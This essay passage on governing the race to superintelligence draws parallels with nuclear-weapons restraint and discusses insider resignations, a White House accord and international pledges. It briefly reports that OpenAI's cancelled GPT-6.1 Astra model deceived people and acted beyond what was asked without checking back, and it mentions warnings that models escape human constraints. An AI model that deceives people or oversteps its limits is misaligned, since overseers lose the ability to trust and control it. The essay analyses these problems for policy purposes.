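Narrow AI systems can be very useful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helped two of its developers win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't run a company or attack a network. A government that mainly wants better medicines could fund more tools like it.

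Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is trying to build a more general substitute, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that his non-profit, LawZero, has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. That is less than one ten-thousandth of what the five companies have committed, so even a good substitute might arrive late.

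The main argument against substitutes is that customers want autonomy. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an AI that acts on its own will usually beat one that waits for a person, because the person is slow and expensive. He would be right when supervision costs more than the losses it prevents. If an AI completes a task for $10 and a person needs half an hour, at $60 an hour, to supervise it, supervision raises the price from $10 to $40. It is then worth paying for only if it prevents more than $30 of losses per task on average, for instance a $1,000 mistake in more than 3% of tasks.

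Supervised AI can compete while AI agents are unreliable, but it loses customers as the agents become more reliable. Buyers also count only their own losses, so mistakes that harm other people give them little reason to pay for a supervisor unless the law makes them liable.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that what makes an AI model attractive can be closely related to what makes it dangerous. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people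 asked without checking back.

OpenAI showed real restraint by cancelling one release while in a race with other companies. But it gave up little by the standards of the industry, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. Like the American government in 1963, OpenAI had an adequate replacement for what it gave up. It also remained free to train a successor.

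Substitutes for superintelligence are least convincing for a state that wants power over its rivals. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a government that wanted that advantage would not accept a protein model instead. The cube-root rule made giant bombs wasteful, but no known law makes one very capable AI less useful than ten weaker ones. Ten weaker ones may do as well on work that divides into parts, but they may never solve a problem that is too hard for any of them.

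### Objections from inside

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

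Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's former colleague accepted his description of the danger but stayed. Weapons scientists rarely got such an answer. When the General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, its critics in government disputed its moral and strategic arguments. In AI, the disagreement is about whether leaving or stopping would help, so more warnings from staff may not change many leaders' minds.

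*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) argues for leaving. Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

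The history of nuclear weapons supports both leaving a weapons project and staying in it. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer building an atomic bomb, and the Americans finished theirs without him. Sakharov stayed in the Soviet program, where he failed to stop the Tsar Bomba test but halved the bomb's yield. By his own figures, staying spared hundreds of thousands of people. His work also gave Khrushchev a bomb, and his presence may have made the project look more responsible than it was.

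Staff have more power when many of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because the company could not have functioned without them, but they used it to reinstate the executive leading OpenAI in the AI race. Mass departures over safety could also slow a company, though its rivals would hire some of the staff and take some of the customers.

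Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. An outside evaluator can publish what a company would prefer to keep quiet, but it depends on people inside the company being willing to talk to it.

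OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 illustrated this dependence. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems could still be monitored, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term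 interests.

OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about secrets and also enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. The researchers feared that the episode had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is true.

The best-known case from the nuclear age is similarly ambiguous. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. The original charges mentioned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, but the majority based its decision on his character and associations. Whatever the commissioners' motives, government scientists learned that an adviser whose advice was rejected could later lose his career.

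AI researchers can object more openly than the advisers of 1949, who objected in secret. Coxon could publish his objections the same day. But insiders had the most effect on weapons that few other people wanted, as when the Soviet radiological programme lost its sponsors. Customers, investors and governments all want AI, so a company can usually replace whoever leaves.

### What governments and companies have promised

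The most prominent American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates they added in December:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
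- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

These steps are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the steps limits how capable an AI the companies may build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the five companies with $3 trillion in commitments, are not among the signatories.

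The accord could become stronger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. An auditor with real access could also find problems that a company had missed or hidden. But earlier promises give little reason for confidence. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them the next year. Biden built an executive order on those commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

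The accord's title also makes it harder to establish a norm against building superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title refers broadly to AI, because Trump prefers that name. A norm against building a weapon requires a word for that weapon. When the government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a demand to prohibit superintelligence can sound like a demand to prohibit all AI.

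In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. The statement is the closest parallel to the advice of 1949 because it objects to building superintelligence at all. Unlike that advice, it was public and left open the possibility of going ahead later.

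International agreements are weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but he can't compel them to do so.

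China has given one sign of official concern. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit China to anything, and a government that is behind in a race has reasons to recommend caution. Still, a state that would hold back if its rival did needs some evidence that the rival sees the danger, and the essay provides some.

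Some rules are binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not ban them from building superintelligence. The pledges to keep a human in the loop cover only nuclear weapons.

Bengio compares the present moment to 1946, when the United States, through Bernard Baruch, offered to put atomic weapons under international control. He writes that the plan failed because neither side would leave the arms race first. The plan's terms also worked against it, since the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishment for violations. A proposal to freeze AI at today's level could likewise fail because it would leave one country ahead.

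The test ban of 1963 succeeded partly because the public feared fallout and because countries could detect a breach. AI has begun to produce similar public pressure, including a movement called Team Human that is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the scientists' letter, from October 2026, also asked for AI breaches to be made public. Such disclosure would provide some of the visibility that AI agreements lack by revealing accidents, but a company that quietly crossed a limit without causing one could still escape notice.

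### Technologies that people left alone

People have also declined to build technologies other than weapons. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, and says that many need much more analysis.

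Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, applies the same idea to AI. She argues that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider trying to stop it from being built. Matuschak, in notes on the piece, highlights her complaint that AI researchers hope to create something like a god but give up on slowing down because "coordinating people seems hard". One of Grace's examples is the genetic modification of human beings, which might make a country more competitive, yet governments have barely pursued it and did not need a treaty to hold back.

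Such lists are selective, and someone who collects only examples of restraint can't tell how common it is. Finding 160 cases would be encouraging if there were 300 dangerous and tempting technologies, but restraint would be a rare exception if there were 10,000. Maas points to an error in the other direction, since technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study and historians probably miss many of them. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the list shows that restraint is possible but not that it is likely.

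The cases also have competing explanations:

| Technology | What happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists paused them voluntarily | They expected to resume under safety rules, and soon did |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it | Few people wanted it |
| Nuclear power | Several countries restricted or abandoned it | Plants were expensive and other fuels were cheaper |
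| Early electric cars | Petrol cars displaced them | Batteries were poor |

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI when Grace's essay appeared, commented that he agreed with many of her points but thought she had grouped together very different actions, such as investing less in computing, moving researchers to safety work, and being more careful about releases. The distinction matters for judging the events of 2026. OpenAI held back a release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the White House Accord is about oversight. A state or company could hold back a release and accept oversight while still racing to superintelligence.

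A better comparison for AI would be chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, because private companies sold them at a profit and they endangered people everywhere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The treaty worked even though the chemicals were lucrative and many countries used them. But chemical companies could sell replacements that kept food just as cold, whereas AI developers have no agreed replacement for superintelligence.
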